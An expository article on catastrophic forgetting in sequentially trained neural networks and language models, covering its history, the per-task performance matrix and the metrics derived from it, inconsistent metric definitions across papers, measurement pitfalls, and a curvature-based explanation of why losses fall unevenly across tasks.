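# Catastrophic forgetting in sequentially trained models: per-task measurement and where the losses fall

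## What catastrophic forgetting is and when it occurs

Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden and severe loss of earlier learning when an artificial neural network trains on something new. Older papers call it catastrophic interference. It matters whenever people update an existing model instead of building a new one. For example, a company that trains its language model to write better code may make the model worse at arithmetic, or at a language that nobody tested.

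Catastrophic forgetting occurs even in very small models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with two million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine what a network outputs) on four exercises with three-digit numbers, in this order: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. Each exercise is a task, meaning a dataset that has its own test and serves as one stage of training. The model learned every task in turn, but as it learned each new one, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. Nobody had tried to remove the earlier skills, but training no longer included examples of those tasks.

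### Why the old task suffers

Training consists of many small corrections. A program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs get worse) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is gradient descent. Take a network that has learned task A and now trains only on task B. Each correction has the form

θ ← θ − η ∇L_B(θ)

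where θ stands for all the weights, L_B for the loss on B, and ∇L_B for its gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The loss on A does not occur in the formula. A step that lowers L_B may leave A unharmed or ruin it, and the procedure treats both cases alike.

Catastrophic forgetting depends on shared weights. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) notes that tasks with entirely separate parameters would not interfere at all. In an ordinary network, training on a later task B changes weights that an earlier task A needs, and how much performance on A drops depends on how far the two tasks pull those weights in conflicting directions.

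A network that forgets an old task usually has enough capacity for both the old task and the new one. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) illustrates this with one network and two tasks, A and B. The network forgets A if it trains on A and then on B, but it learns both if the training interleaves examples of the two. Some setting of the weights therefore serves both tasks, but training on B alone does not steer the network toward it. In their four-task sequence, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before each new task, used it to generate examples of the old tasks, and added those examples to the training data. This technique, called replay, eliminated the forgetting.

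Some models do run out of capacity. Marek and colleagues also trained a model with six million parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 17,000 per parameter, and then tried to improve its Spanish while holding its other predictions steady. That model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, whereas a model trained on just 20 tokens per parameter improved without that loss.

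### Origins, and the stability–plasticity dilemma

Researchers expected some interference from the start, but Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that it might be mild, because the many small weight changes that serve a new task could mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this in 1989 with school arithmetic, and *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports their results. They trained a network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 1+1 and 9+1, until it had learned them all, and then on 17 sums involving two. Within one to five trials on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none of the old sums correctly.

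The word "catastrophic" came from a comparison with people. In experiments Barnes and Underwood published in 1959, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They also forgot the old pairs, but more gradually than the networks did. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another. He also found that more training did not steadily improve a network's ability to distinguish those items from new ones, and could weaken it.

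In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) disputed the alarming reading. They rebuilt the arithmetic network and removed the sums that the ones and twos sets had in common, which left 16 in each. Correct answers on the ones still fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five. But when they put the ones back into the training, three passes raised the score from 12.5% to 86.3%. The network relearned the ones faster than it learned a new set of similar difficulty, so some trace of them had survived in the weights. Hetherington and Seidenberg attributed the severity of the loss to training in rigid blocks, which is little like how children learn arithmetic.

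French attributed catastrophic forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise from its examples to new cases, so the problem is hard to remove. In the 1990s, several groups reduced the overlap between the internal patterns that different inputs produce. Their networks forgot less, but networks with such sparse patterns also generalised less well.

This difficulty is a case of the stability–plasticity dilemma, a name that *Adaptive resonance theory* traces to Stephen Grossberg's work in 1980. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) defines it as a learning system's need for both plasticity, to take in new knowledge, and stability, to keep the old. A system with too much plasticity constantly forgets, while one with too much stability cannot learn properly.

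### A chain of tasks

Researchers study forgetting in several training settings, and a loss means something slightly different in each. The arithmetic experiments of 1989 and the four exercises of 2026 train models on tasks in sequence. The experimenter knows exactly what the model learned and in which order, and can test every earlier task after each stage. The per-task scores in later sections come from this setting.

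### A single fine-tune of a pretrained model

Language models usually have no list of earlier tasks. They are first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of example answers, typically so that it follows instructions. Reinforcement learning may come next, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

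In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) test for forgetting by comparing the loss of the base model and the fine-tuned model on data unlike the fine-tuning data. If the loss is much higher after fine-tuning, the model has forgotten. Many studies report this loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Because pretraining taught the model many things at once, the result depends on what the evaluator tests, and an untested ability can disappear unnoticed.

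Some forgetting is normal during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models on conversational data and tracked six tests of general ability. The general score fell every time, and it fell further at higher learning rates, even between runs that had reached the same loss on the new data. However, Marek and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate requires proportionally more training steps, with diminishing benefit.

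The length of pretraining also matters. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer pretraining can produce a better base model that is worse after fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues attribute such results to a shortage of spare capacity. Rofin and colleagues doubt that capacity fully explains them, because changing the learning rate alone changes the outcome. They point instead to the curvature of the loss around the weights, which is sharper after a long pretraining run.

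Faster learning can come with more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that learned to answer science questions faster under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning, and lost more of its earlier abilities. But when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, the model learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, even though LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only small low-rank additions to them. The model forgot least when they combined replay with a penalty on changed predictions. Slowing or restricting learning therefore does not guarantee stability, at least in a model of that size.

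### Class-incremental learning

A classifier that keeps adding classes has an extra difficulty because its new output classes compete with the old ones. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) isolated this difficulty by varying what the network had to decide at test time. They split MNIST (handwritten digits) into five stages of two digits each, and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) into ten stages of ten classes each. In the task-incremental version, the network is given the stage each test image comes from. In the domain-incremental version, it is not given the stage, but the possible answers, such as "odd" and "even", are the same at every stage. In the class-incremental version, it must choose among all the classes from the stages so far.

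| Version | Choice at test on MNIST | MNIST, in sequence | MNIST, all data together | CIFAR-100, in sequence | CIFAR-100, all data together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Two digits from a known stage | 84.3% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 78.8% |
| Domain-incremental | Odd or even | 60.1% | 98.6% | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Class-incremental | All ten digits | 19.9% | 98.2% | 7.7% | 49.8% |

The figures are average accuracies at the end of training, and the networks in the "in sequence" columns had no protection against forgetting. Guessing would score 50% in the first two MNIST rows and 10% in the last, so the rows are not directly comparable. The 19.9% accuracy is almost exactly what a network would score if it always answered with one of the two digits from the final stage and classified those two correctly.

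Overwritten weights only partly explain low class-incremental scores. Van de Ven and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier stages. It raised the task-incremental MNIST score to 99.1% but left the class-incremental score at 20.6%. Replaying 100 stored images per class raised the class-incremental score to 88.8%. They hypothesise that a network never trained on 1s and 2s in the same stage has no chance to learn to tell them apart, however well it retains what it learned about each. A class-incremental score therefore reflects both forgetting and distinctions the network never learned, so it is not comparable to the drop a language model shows after one fine-tune.

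### Architectures, and what an average conceals

An architecture is the way a network's parts fit together and which weights different inputs share. Since forgetting depends on that sharing, the architecture may affect which abilities suffer. Five kinds recur in the studies:

- A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image.
- A transformer processes text with attention, a mechanism through which each token draws on the other tokens most relevant to it.
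- A state-space model reads a sequence step by step and carries forward a running summary of fixed size.
- A hybrid model combines attention with a state-space or similar recurrent component.
- A mixture of experts contains many parallel sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so different inputs use partly different weights.

Two models can react differently to the same fine-tuning data. In *Where Should LoRA Go?*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two small hybrids on the same 2,000 general conversations. With LoRA additions in all its layers, Qwen3.5-0.8B fell from 29.7% to 14.1% on grade-school mathematics and lost about four points on commonsense questions, while its scores on broad knowledge and science questions hardly changed. Falcon-H1-0.5B improved at mathematics by up to 10.9 points, depending on which components received the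 additions. Borobia and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each hybrid arranges its components, but the experiment cannot establish this because the two models also differ in size and pretraining, and each result comes from a single run.

Qwen3.5-0.8B lost a little under five points on average across its four tests. A model that lost five points on every test would have nearly the same average, but its users would notice quite different effects. In an extreme example from a 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues, a network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network that kept the old task perfectly and learned nothing of the new one.

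The central question is therefore where the losses fall. Forgetting is concentrated when a few tasks, data types or test items account for most of the loss, and spread when the loss extends across everything the model has learned. A data type is a class of test material, which may be a modality such as images or speech, a domain such as medicine, a language, or a kind of content such as facts, skills or safety behaviour.

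*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes fine-tuning the open model Nemotron 3 Super with replay, lists misalignment, weakened safety, and poorer reasoning among the forms that forgetting can take. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Thede and colleagues in which forgetting affected not only facts but also instruction following, performance across languages, and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It also cites evidence that a stable overall score can hide large losses on individual examples when newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones.

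## The per-task performance matrix and the scores computed from it

To find out which tasks lose performance, an evaluator has to test the model on each task separately and repeat the tests as training goes on. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed recording the results in a performance matrix, which studies of sequential training still use. The model trains on T tasks in order, and after each one the evaluator tests it on all T tasks, including those it has not trained on yet. The entry R(i,j) is the score on task j after training on tasks 1 to i.

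Here is the matrix for an invented model, Model X, that learns four tasks. The scores are percentages of correct answers on four-option multiple-choice tests, so guessing would give a score of about 25.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 80 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| After task 2 | 78 | 80 | 31 | 25 |
| After task 3 | 74 | 76 | 80 | 28 |
| After task 4 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 |

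The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the score on each task just after the model trained on it. Model X scored 80 in every diagonal cell, so it learned all four tasks equally well. The cells below the diagonal hold scores on earlier tasks, and the cells above it hold scores on tasks the model has not yet trained on. The last row holds the finished model's scores on all the tasks.

Each column tracks Model X's score on one task over the course of training. Its score on task 1, for example, fell from 80 to 78, 74 and then 70. The difference between neighbouring rows is the effect of one stage of training. Training on task 4 lowered the score on task 1 by 4 points, task 2 by 6 and task 3 by 10, which accounts for 20 of the 30 points Model X lost in total. This can't be seen from the last row alone, where the scores on those three tasks are all 70.

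Evaluators can also test more than once per task, which, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato point out, turns each column into a learning curve. A single fine-tune of a pretrained model gives only two rows, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. This matrix usually has no diagonal because the benchmarks were never stages of training.

### Scores that summarise the matrix

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

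ACC = (1/T) Σ R(T,j), summed over j = 1, …, T

For Model X it is 72.5. This average does not separate forgetting from poor learning, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato paired it with backward transfer, the mean change on earlier tasks from just after the model learned each one to the end:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ [R(T,j) − R(j,j)], summed over j = 1, …, T−1

The sum leaves out the last task because no training follows it. Model X has a backward transfer of −10. Negative values mean forgetting, and positive values mean that later training improved performance on earlier tasks.

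Backward transfer ignores everything that happened between the first score and the last. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed comparing the final score with the best earlier one instead. Per-task forgetting is then

f(j) = [highest R(i,j) for i < T] − R(T,j)

and average forgetting is the mean of f(j) over all tasks except the last. For Model X it is 10, the mirror image of its backward transfer, because no task ever rose above the score it had when first learned.

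The two scores differ in size when performance on a task improves after the model learns it and then declines. Suppose the model scores 80 on a task when it learns it, 88 after the next stage, and 70 at the end. The task adds −10 to the backward-transfer sum and 18 to the forgetting sum. The forgetting sum includes 8 extra points because it also counts the improvement that the model gained from a later task and then lost.

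*Uniform Herding* (Subedi, 2026) reports average forgetting and backward transfer for three ways of replaying stored images while a network learns CIFAR-100 in ten stages. iCaRL, an established replay method, had average forgetting of 24.87 points and backward transfer of −24.87, so no old task ever rose above its initial accuracy. Subedi's own method had 17.22 and −16.91, so at least one task improved for a while after it was first learned.

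The gap between backward transfer and forgetting from the best score can be proportionally much wider. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, trained a model to reconstruct brain scans from one clinical group after another. In one configuration, backward transfer was only −0.14 decibels, which on its own would suggest almost no forgetting, but forgetting from the best score was 0.87 decibels.

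Measuring forgetting from each task's best score requires more testing. Backward transfer needs only the diagonal and the last row, which for ten tasks is 19 test results. Average forgetting, which uses the best score, needs the whole lower triangle, or 55 results. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026), which evaluates language models that update a memory as they go, reduces the work by looking for the best score only at selected checkpoints, so it misses any peak between them.

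Relative forgetting divides the loss by what the model had to lose. In the version used by *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), it is

1 − R(T,j) / R(j,j)

A fall from 80 to 70 is a relative loss of 12.5%, and a fall from 30 to 20 is one of 33%. A relative loss of 1, or 100%, means the score has dropped to zero.

Two further scores concern learning rather than loss. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps with a task before the model trains on it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the score on each task one stage before its turn, subtract the score b(j) of an untrained network, and average:

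FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ [R(j−1,j) − b(j)], summed over j = 2, …, T

If an untrained network scores 25 on every test, Model X gained 0, 6 and 3 points in this way, so its forward transfer is their average, 3.

Intransigence, which Chaudhry and colleagues introduced alongside their forgetting measure, is a model's inability to learn a new task. To measure it, they train a reference model on the data of tasks 1 to k together and subtract the sequential model's score on task k, R(k,k), from the reference model's. If the reference model scored 85 on task 4, Model X, which scored 80, would have an intransigence of 5 on that task. Lower forgetting usually comes with higher intransigence, so the two scores measure the two sides of the stability–plasticity dilemma.

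### Equal averages, different damage

A second invented model, Model Y, also reached 80 on each of the four tasks when it learned them. Its final scores are 50, 80, 80 and 80. It lost 30 points on task 1 and none on the others, whereas Model X lost 10 points on each of three tasks. Every average defined so far is the same for both models.

Two ordinary statistics separate them. Both start from each task's share of the total loss:

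p(j) = f(j) / [f(1) + … + f(T−1)]

The worst task's share is the largest p(j). The effective number of forgotten tasks is 1 / Σ p(j)². It equals n when the loss falls equally on n tasks and 1 when it all falls on one task. Uneven losses give values in between, so losses of 20, 5 and 5 points give an effective number of 2.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores | 70, 70, 70, 80 | 50, 80, 80, 80 |
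| Final average accuracy | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Backward transfer | −10 | −10 |
| Average forgetting | 10 | 10 |
| Average relative forgetting | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Worst task's share of the loss | 1/3 | 1 |
| Effective number of forgotten tasks | 3 | 1 |

Papers seldom report either statistic. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists five standard measures: average accuracy, average forgetting, forward transfer, backward transfer and running time. None of them measures how concentrated the losses are across tasks. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the effective-number formula to count the combinations of text features that share a route through a mixture of experts, but does not apply it to losses across tasks.

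*CFA* (November 2026), a paper on fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, introduced a measure of how concentrated forgetting is across benchmarks. The paper replaces the mean over all benchmarks, which it calls "the standard reported quantity", with a worst-k curve. Each point on the curve is the average of the k worst relative changes in benchmark score from the base model to the tuned one, for k from one to the number of benchmarks. The curve starts at the single worst loss and ends at the usual mean.

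For the three earlier tasks of the invented models, Model X's curve is flat at −12.5%, while Model Y's is −37.5% at k = 1, −18.75% at k = 2 and −12.5% at k = 3. The curve is more informative than a single concentration statistic because it shows how large the worst losses are as well as how unevenly they fall. However, the worst benchmarks are chosen after the results are known, so with small tests the left end of the curve partly reflects bad luck.

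When a paper reports losses task by task, readers can calculate each task's share of the total loss. In Subedi's experiment, a simple replay store with random replacement lost between 51 and 59 points on each of the nine earlier tasks. The worst task accounts for about 12% of the total, barely above the 11% that an even split would give. Subedi's own method lost far less overall, but its losses were less even, ranging from 8.1 to 30.1 points, with the worst task accounting for about 19% of the total. Average forgetting alone would have shown the improvement but not the unevenness.

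Chen and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on TRACE, a sequence of eight language tasks. They report final scores on each task but only one backward-transfer figure per method. When all the tasks shared one set of LoRA weights, backward transfer was −19.0 and the final score on one arithmetic task was 7.4%. They don't report the score just after training on that task, so a reader cannot tell whether the model forgot the arithmetic or never learned it.

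Another problem is that gains cancel losses. If Model X had finished at 60, 90, 90 and 80, its backward transfer would be zero and its final average accuracy 80, the same as if nothing had changed, although task 1 had lost 20 points. Average forgetting as Chaudhry and colleagues define it would also be zero, because a task that ends above its best earlier score counts as negative forgetting.

Subedi avoids this by including the final score in the search for the best one. A task that ends at its peak then counts as zero, and average forgetting in the example is 6.7 points. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of ten biomedical language datasets, sets negative losses to zero for the same reason. Calculating each task's share of the total loss also requires setting negative losses to zero, since a task that improved has no meaningful share. The gains are then worth reporting separately, because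 a model that improved on two tasks and declined on one differs from a model that only declined.

### One name, several quantities

The definitions of these scores vary more than their names, though sometimes only the sign differs. Chen and colleagues summarise their main result as a fall in "−BWT" from 11.2% to 4.5%, while their detailed results list backward transfer (BWT) as −11.2 and −4.5. A reader who misses the minus sign in "−BWT" could mistake the better model for the worse one.

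Díaz-Rodríguez, Lomonaco and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, average the changes in performance on old tasks after every stage, so that the score describes the whole of training. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on classifying malicious software, does the same. This average is often milder than the change measured at the end, because it includes early stages, when performance on old tasks has had little time to decline.

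Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also split backward transfer into two scores. "Remembering" is 1 minus the size of any negative backward transfer, and "positive backward transfer" is backward transfer with negative values set to zero. In their test on CIFAR-100, a network with no real protection against forgetting had a remembering score of 0.67, meaning an average loss of 33 points. Mai and colleagues keep only the positive part, so by their formula a model that forgot everything has a backward transfer of zero.

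Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, depart furthest from the original definition of backward transfer. They train image classifiers on photographs from successive periods between 2004 and 2014, and define backward transfer as the average of the raw scores below the diagonal. One method has a backward transfer of 76.5% by this definition. It averaged 76.6% when tested on each period just after training on it, so its performance on old photographs hardly changed. Under the original definition, a backward transfer of 76.5% would mean that scores on old tasks had risen by an average of 76.5 percentage points.

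Definitions of forward transfer vary as much. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, Mai and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and *FreeMOCA* all average raw scores above the diagonal, without subtracting what an untrained network would get. In the experiment by Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, five different training methods all had a forward transfer of exactly 0.1. Each task had ten classes, so a network that guessed would get the same score. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines forward transfer as the score on each task just after training on it, minus the score of a separate model trained on that task alone. That quantity is closer to intransigence with its sign reversed.

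Even average forgetting has variants. *Knowing when we do not know* (2021) divides the summed losses by the number of all tasks so far, including the newest, which shrinks the result by a quarter when there are four tasks. Applied to the matrix of Model X, the definitions give these values:

| Name | What the formula averages | Source | Model X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer | Change from first learned to the end | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | −10 |
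| Backward transfer | Change after every later stage | Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues; *FreeMOCA* | −7 |
| Positive backward transfer | The same, with a negative result set to zero | Mai and colleagues | 0 |
| Backward transfer | Raw scores below the diagonal | Lin and colleagues | 73 |
| Forward transfer | Score one stage early, minus an untrained network's | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 3 |
| Forward transfer | Raw scores above the diagonal | Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues | 26.5 |
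| Average forgetting | Summed losses divided by T−1 | Chaudhry and colleagues | 10 |
| Average forgetting | Summed losses divided by T | *Knowing when we do not know* | 7.5 |

Comparing figures across papers therefore requires the formulas, or better, the matrices.

### A task barely learned has little to lose

Per-task losses are also easy to misread when the tasks start from different accuracies. On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, a model that reached 30% can lose about 5 points before it falls to chance, while a model that reached 80% can lose 55. If both fell to chance, the first would look stable and the second fragile, even though both had lost all of their above-chance accuracy.

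Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a network on 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, the final average accuracy was 53% and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, accuracy was 43% and backward transfer was −40 points, so more training per task seems to have made forgetting five times worse.

ACC and BWT can also be combined to calculate how well the network had first learned the tasks. The average of the diagonal equals ACC − BWT × (T−1)/T, which gives about 61% for one pass and 81% for five. About two thirds of the additional forgetting came from the five-pass network's higher starting accuracy, and the rest from its lower final accuracy. Its final average accuracy was 10 points lower than the one-pass network's, a much smaller gap than the 32-point difference in BWT.

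Relative forgetting only partly solves this problem. A fall from 30% to 25% on the four-option test is a relative loss of 17%, although the model now does no better than guessing. The measure would also need a correction for chance. It is safest to publish the diagonal next to the losses, particularly when comparing architectures that may learn the same task to different levels.

Class-incremental learning has a version of the same problem, because each new stage adds classes and makes the test harder. In *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023) consider a classifier that always guesses at random, over five tasks of two classes each. It scores 50% on the first task when there are two classes to choose from, and 10% once there are ten. By the usual formula, it forgets 40 points on task 1, 15 on task 2, 6.7 on task 3 and 2.5 on task 4. Although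 the classifier never learned anything, 62% of its measured forgetting falls on task 1. Forgetting in a class-incremental experiment can therefore be concentrated on one task entirely because the number of classes grows.

### Early tasks have longer to be forgotten

In a sequence of ten tasks, the model trains on nine more tasks between learning the first and taking the final test, but only one more after learning the ninth. A larger performance loss on the first task may therefore be due only to its position. The loss also depends on which tasks come next, since some damage earlier performance and others don't.

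*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from theory, for models that see a continuous stream of data. It derives upper limits on expected forgetting that depend on the amount of data per task, the distance between the best weights for each pair of tasks, and the order of the tasks. Reordering the tasks can lower the limit without changing the training method. Actual forgetting can be well below these limits.

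Task order has a large effect on forgetting. With the TRACE tasks in their standard order, Chen and colleagues measured a backward transfer of −11.2 for an ordinary mixture of experts with 0.6 billion parameters, and −4.5 for their modified design. In one rearranged order, the scores were −18.3 and −9.6, respectively. The modified design forgot less in all three orders they tried.

The brain-imaging study by Mamalakis and colleagues has no such check. Brain tumour scans came last in the training sequence, and the largest losses on earlier groups followed them. The images themselves may well be the cause, because tumours distort the anatomy. But the study never placed tumour scans earlier, so it cannot separate the effect of the images from the effect of coming last.

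To tell whether a loss comes from the task itself or from its position in the training order, experimenters need to train with the task in different positions. Four tasks have 24 possible orders, but four well-chosen orders are enough to put each task in each position once. *MedCL-Bench* trains on its ten datasets in several orders and plots the loss for every combination of order and task. Losses tended to be largest on tasks that require several labels per text, and were typically smaller on question answering and on extracting relations between terms. This pattern recurs across orders, so position alone is unlikely to explain it.

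Another remedy is to measure forgetting over a fixed horizon. *Is One Score Enough?* measures the loss on each task after the same number of later updates, regardless of when the model learned it. In Model X's matrix, the losses after exactly one further stage are 2 points on task 1, 4 on task 2 and 10 on task 3, although the final scores made the three tasks look equally fragile. Task 3 may have lost five times as much as task 1 because it is more fragile, or because training on task 4, which followed it, causes more forgetting. Only training on the tasks in a different order could distinguish these explanations.

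### Scores in different units

Averages and shares assume that a point on one test means the same as a point on another. This is roughly true for image classifiers tested on ten sets of photographs. It is often false for language models, because evaluators may measure one task by accuracy, another by perplexity and a third by ROUGE, which counts the overlap between the words of a generated summary and those of a reference summary. Lower is better for perplexity, but higher is better for accuracy and ROUGE, and there is no reason to treat five points of ROUGE as equal to five points of accuracy.

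An average can mislead even when every task is scored in the same unit. Khadangi (2026), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, trained a language model on general web text, then Wikipedia articles, then worked mathematics problems. At the end, its perplexities on the three were 990, 69 and 31. A variant without one of the model's components had perplexities of 1,285, 55 and 31. The full model looks far better on average, at 363 against 457, but it had lower perplexity only on the web text. The variant did better on Wikipedia, and the two tied on mathematics.

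Yet the variant was better on Wikipedia and very slightly better on mathematics. The web text dominates the average because its perplexities are so large. Averaging the underlying losses and converting the result to a perplexity gives nearly equal scores, 129 for the full model and 130 for the variant. Khadangi reports forgetting separately for perplexity, token accuracy and BLEU, another measure of word overlap, instead of adding them together.

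The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Mamalakis and colleagues compared elastic weight consolidation with their own method, which locks parts of the network that matter for earlier scans. They scored reconstructions using peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on errors at individual points of the image, and structural similarity, which compares local patterns. When the model received two input channels, their method kept a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 17 to 21 decibels on the three earlier groups, against 9 to 15 for elastic weight consolidation, but its average structural similarity was lower, at 0.69 against 0.78. They suggest that this was because the model was trained directly on structural similarity, which favoured elastic weight consolidation because it left the network freer to change.

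Relative changes, such as those in the worst-k curve, have no units, but they are still hard to compare across different kinds of test. A 10% drop in a summary score and a 10% drop in accuracy may matter very differently to users. Shares of the loss are most trustworthy when the tasks all use the same kind of test.

The forgetting score also depends on how a model turns its internal state into an answer. Using the same training procedure, Subedi found average forgetting of 17.2 points when classifying images by their closeness to stored examples of each class, and 47.6 points when using the network's ordinary output layer.

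*The Gentle Collapse* (2026) points out that accuracy can also miss losses, because it changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. If the probability a classifier gives to the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.55, its accuracy stays the same, although it is now close to failing. The paper proposes six continuous scores, based for example on the rank of the correct class or the classifier's confidence in it. These scores may reveal losses on tasks that seemed unaffected.

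### Small tests are noisy

A test contains only a sample of the possible questions, so its score varies with the sample. For n independent items and a true accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). With 250 items and an accuracy of 50%, that is about 3 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a 5-point loss on one task would be weak evidence of forgetting. Using the same questions before and after training usually reduces the error, and counting which individual answers changed makes the comparison more exact.

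Noise also biases average forgetting upwards, because the formula uses the highest of several earlier scores, which is likely to overstate the model's true accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy on task 1 never changes, and each score has an independent error of 3 points. The highest of three earlier scores will then exceed the true accuracy by about 2.5 points on average, and the calculated forgetting will be too high by the same amount. The bias is largest for early tasks, which have the most earlier scores. Backward transfer does not have this bias, since it always uses the score from just after training on the task as its starting point.

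Concentration statistics are least reliable when the total loss is small. If three tasks lose 2, 0 and 1 points, the worst task's share is two thirds, but with tests of 250 items all three losses could be due to chance. If they lose 30, 2 and 2 points, the share is 88%, and errors of a point or two hardly affect it. A task's share of the loss is therefore hard to interpret without the total loss.

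Training runs vary with their random starting weights and the order of examples, and a larger test set does not remove this variation. Subedi trained with three random seeds and a single ordering of the classes. Choosing the stored images carefully instead of at random reduced average forgetting by 1.16 points, but Subedi cautions that three seeds are too few to estimate such a small difference reliably. Estimating the losses on individual tasks takes even more runs, because each loss is averaged over fewer test items than the overall score.

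## Theory: why an update damages one old task more than another

The same weight change from later training can ruin performance on one old task and barely affect another. A standard approximation from calculus explains how.

### Curvature and the direction of the update

Suppose a network has finished training on an old task with weights θ, and later training adds a change d to them. If the change is small, the old task's loss L changes by about

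L(θ + d) − L(θ) ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

The vector g is the gradient of the old task's loss L at θ. The matrix H is the Hessian of L, which describes the loss's curvature. Its entries measure how fast each component of the gradient changes as each weight moves. Training on the old task stops near a minimum of L, where g is close to zero, so the term in g nearly vanishes and the damage comes mainly from the term in H.

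Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the second term as ½‖d‖²κ, where ‖d‖ is the length of the update and κ = dᵀHd / ‖d‖² is the curvature of the loss along it. A short update can therefore do more harm than a long one if the old task's loss rises steeply along the short update and is flat along the long one.

Every old task has its own curvature matrix. Take a network with two weights and two old tasks, both at their minimum. Task 1 has H = diag(10, 0.1), so its loss is steep along weight 1 and nearly flat along weight 2. Task 2 has H = diag(0.1, 10), the reverse. An update of (0.4, 0.05) adds these losses:

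Task 1: ½ (10 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.80

Task 2: ½ (0.1 × 0.4² + 10 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.02

| Update | Length | Loss added to task 1 | Loss added to task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.05) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| (0.05, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| (0.285, 0.285) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

Average forgetting is the same for all three updates, but one task accounts for more than 97% of it in the first two. The totals match because the sum of these two matrices has the same curvature in every direction. In a real network, the direction of an update usually affects the total as well.

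In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to separate skills of a language model, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical answers. They replace H with each skill's Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities on that skill's inputs respond to changes in the weights. When they estimated this matrix from 100 safe replies, a few directions had far higher curvature than the rest.

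An update in a random direction would almost always miss a skill's few sensitive directions. In a model with a billion weights, ten such directions would receive about a hundred-millionth of the update's squared length. But real updates are not random, and their direction can change during training. Springer and colleagues prove that the curvature of the new task's loss can steer training into a skill's sensitive directions, even when the first steps avoid them. Displacement along those directions then grows with the square of training time, and the increase in the skill's loss grows with the fourth power, so doubling the training time multiplies that increase by 16. The result applies only early in training, and the main proof assumes that the base model is already optimal at every skill.

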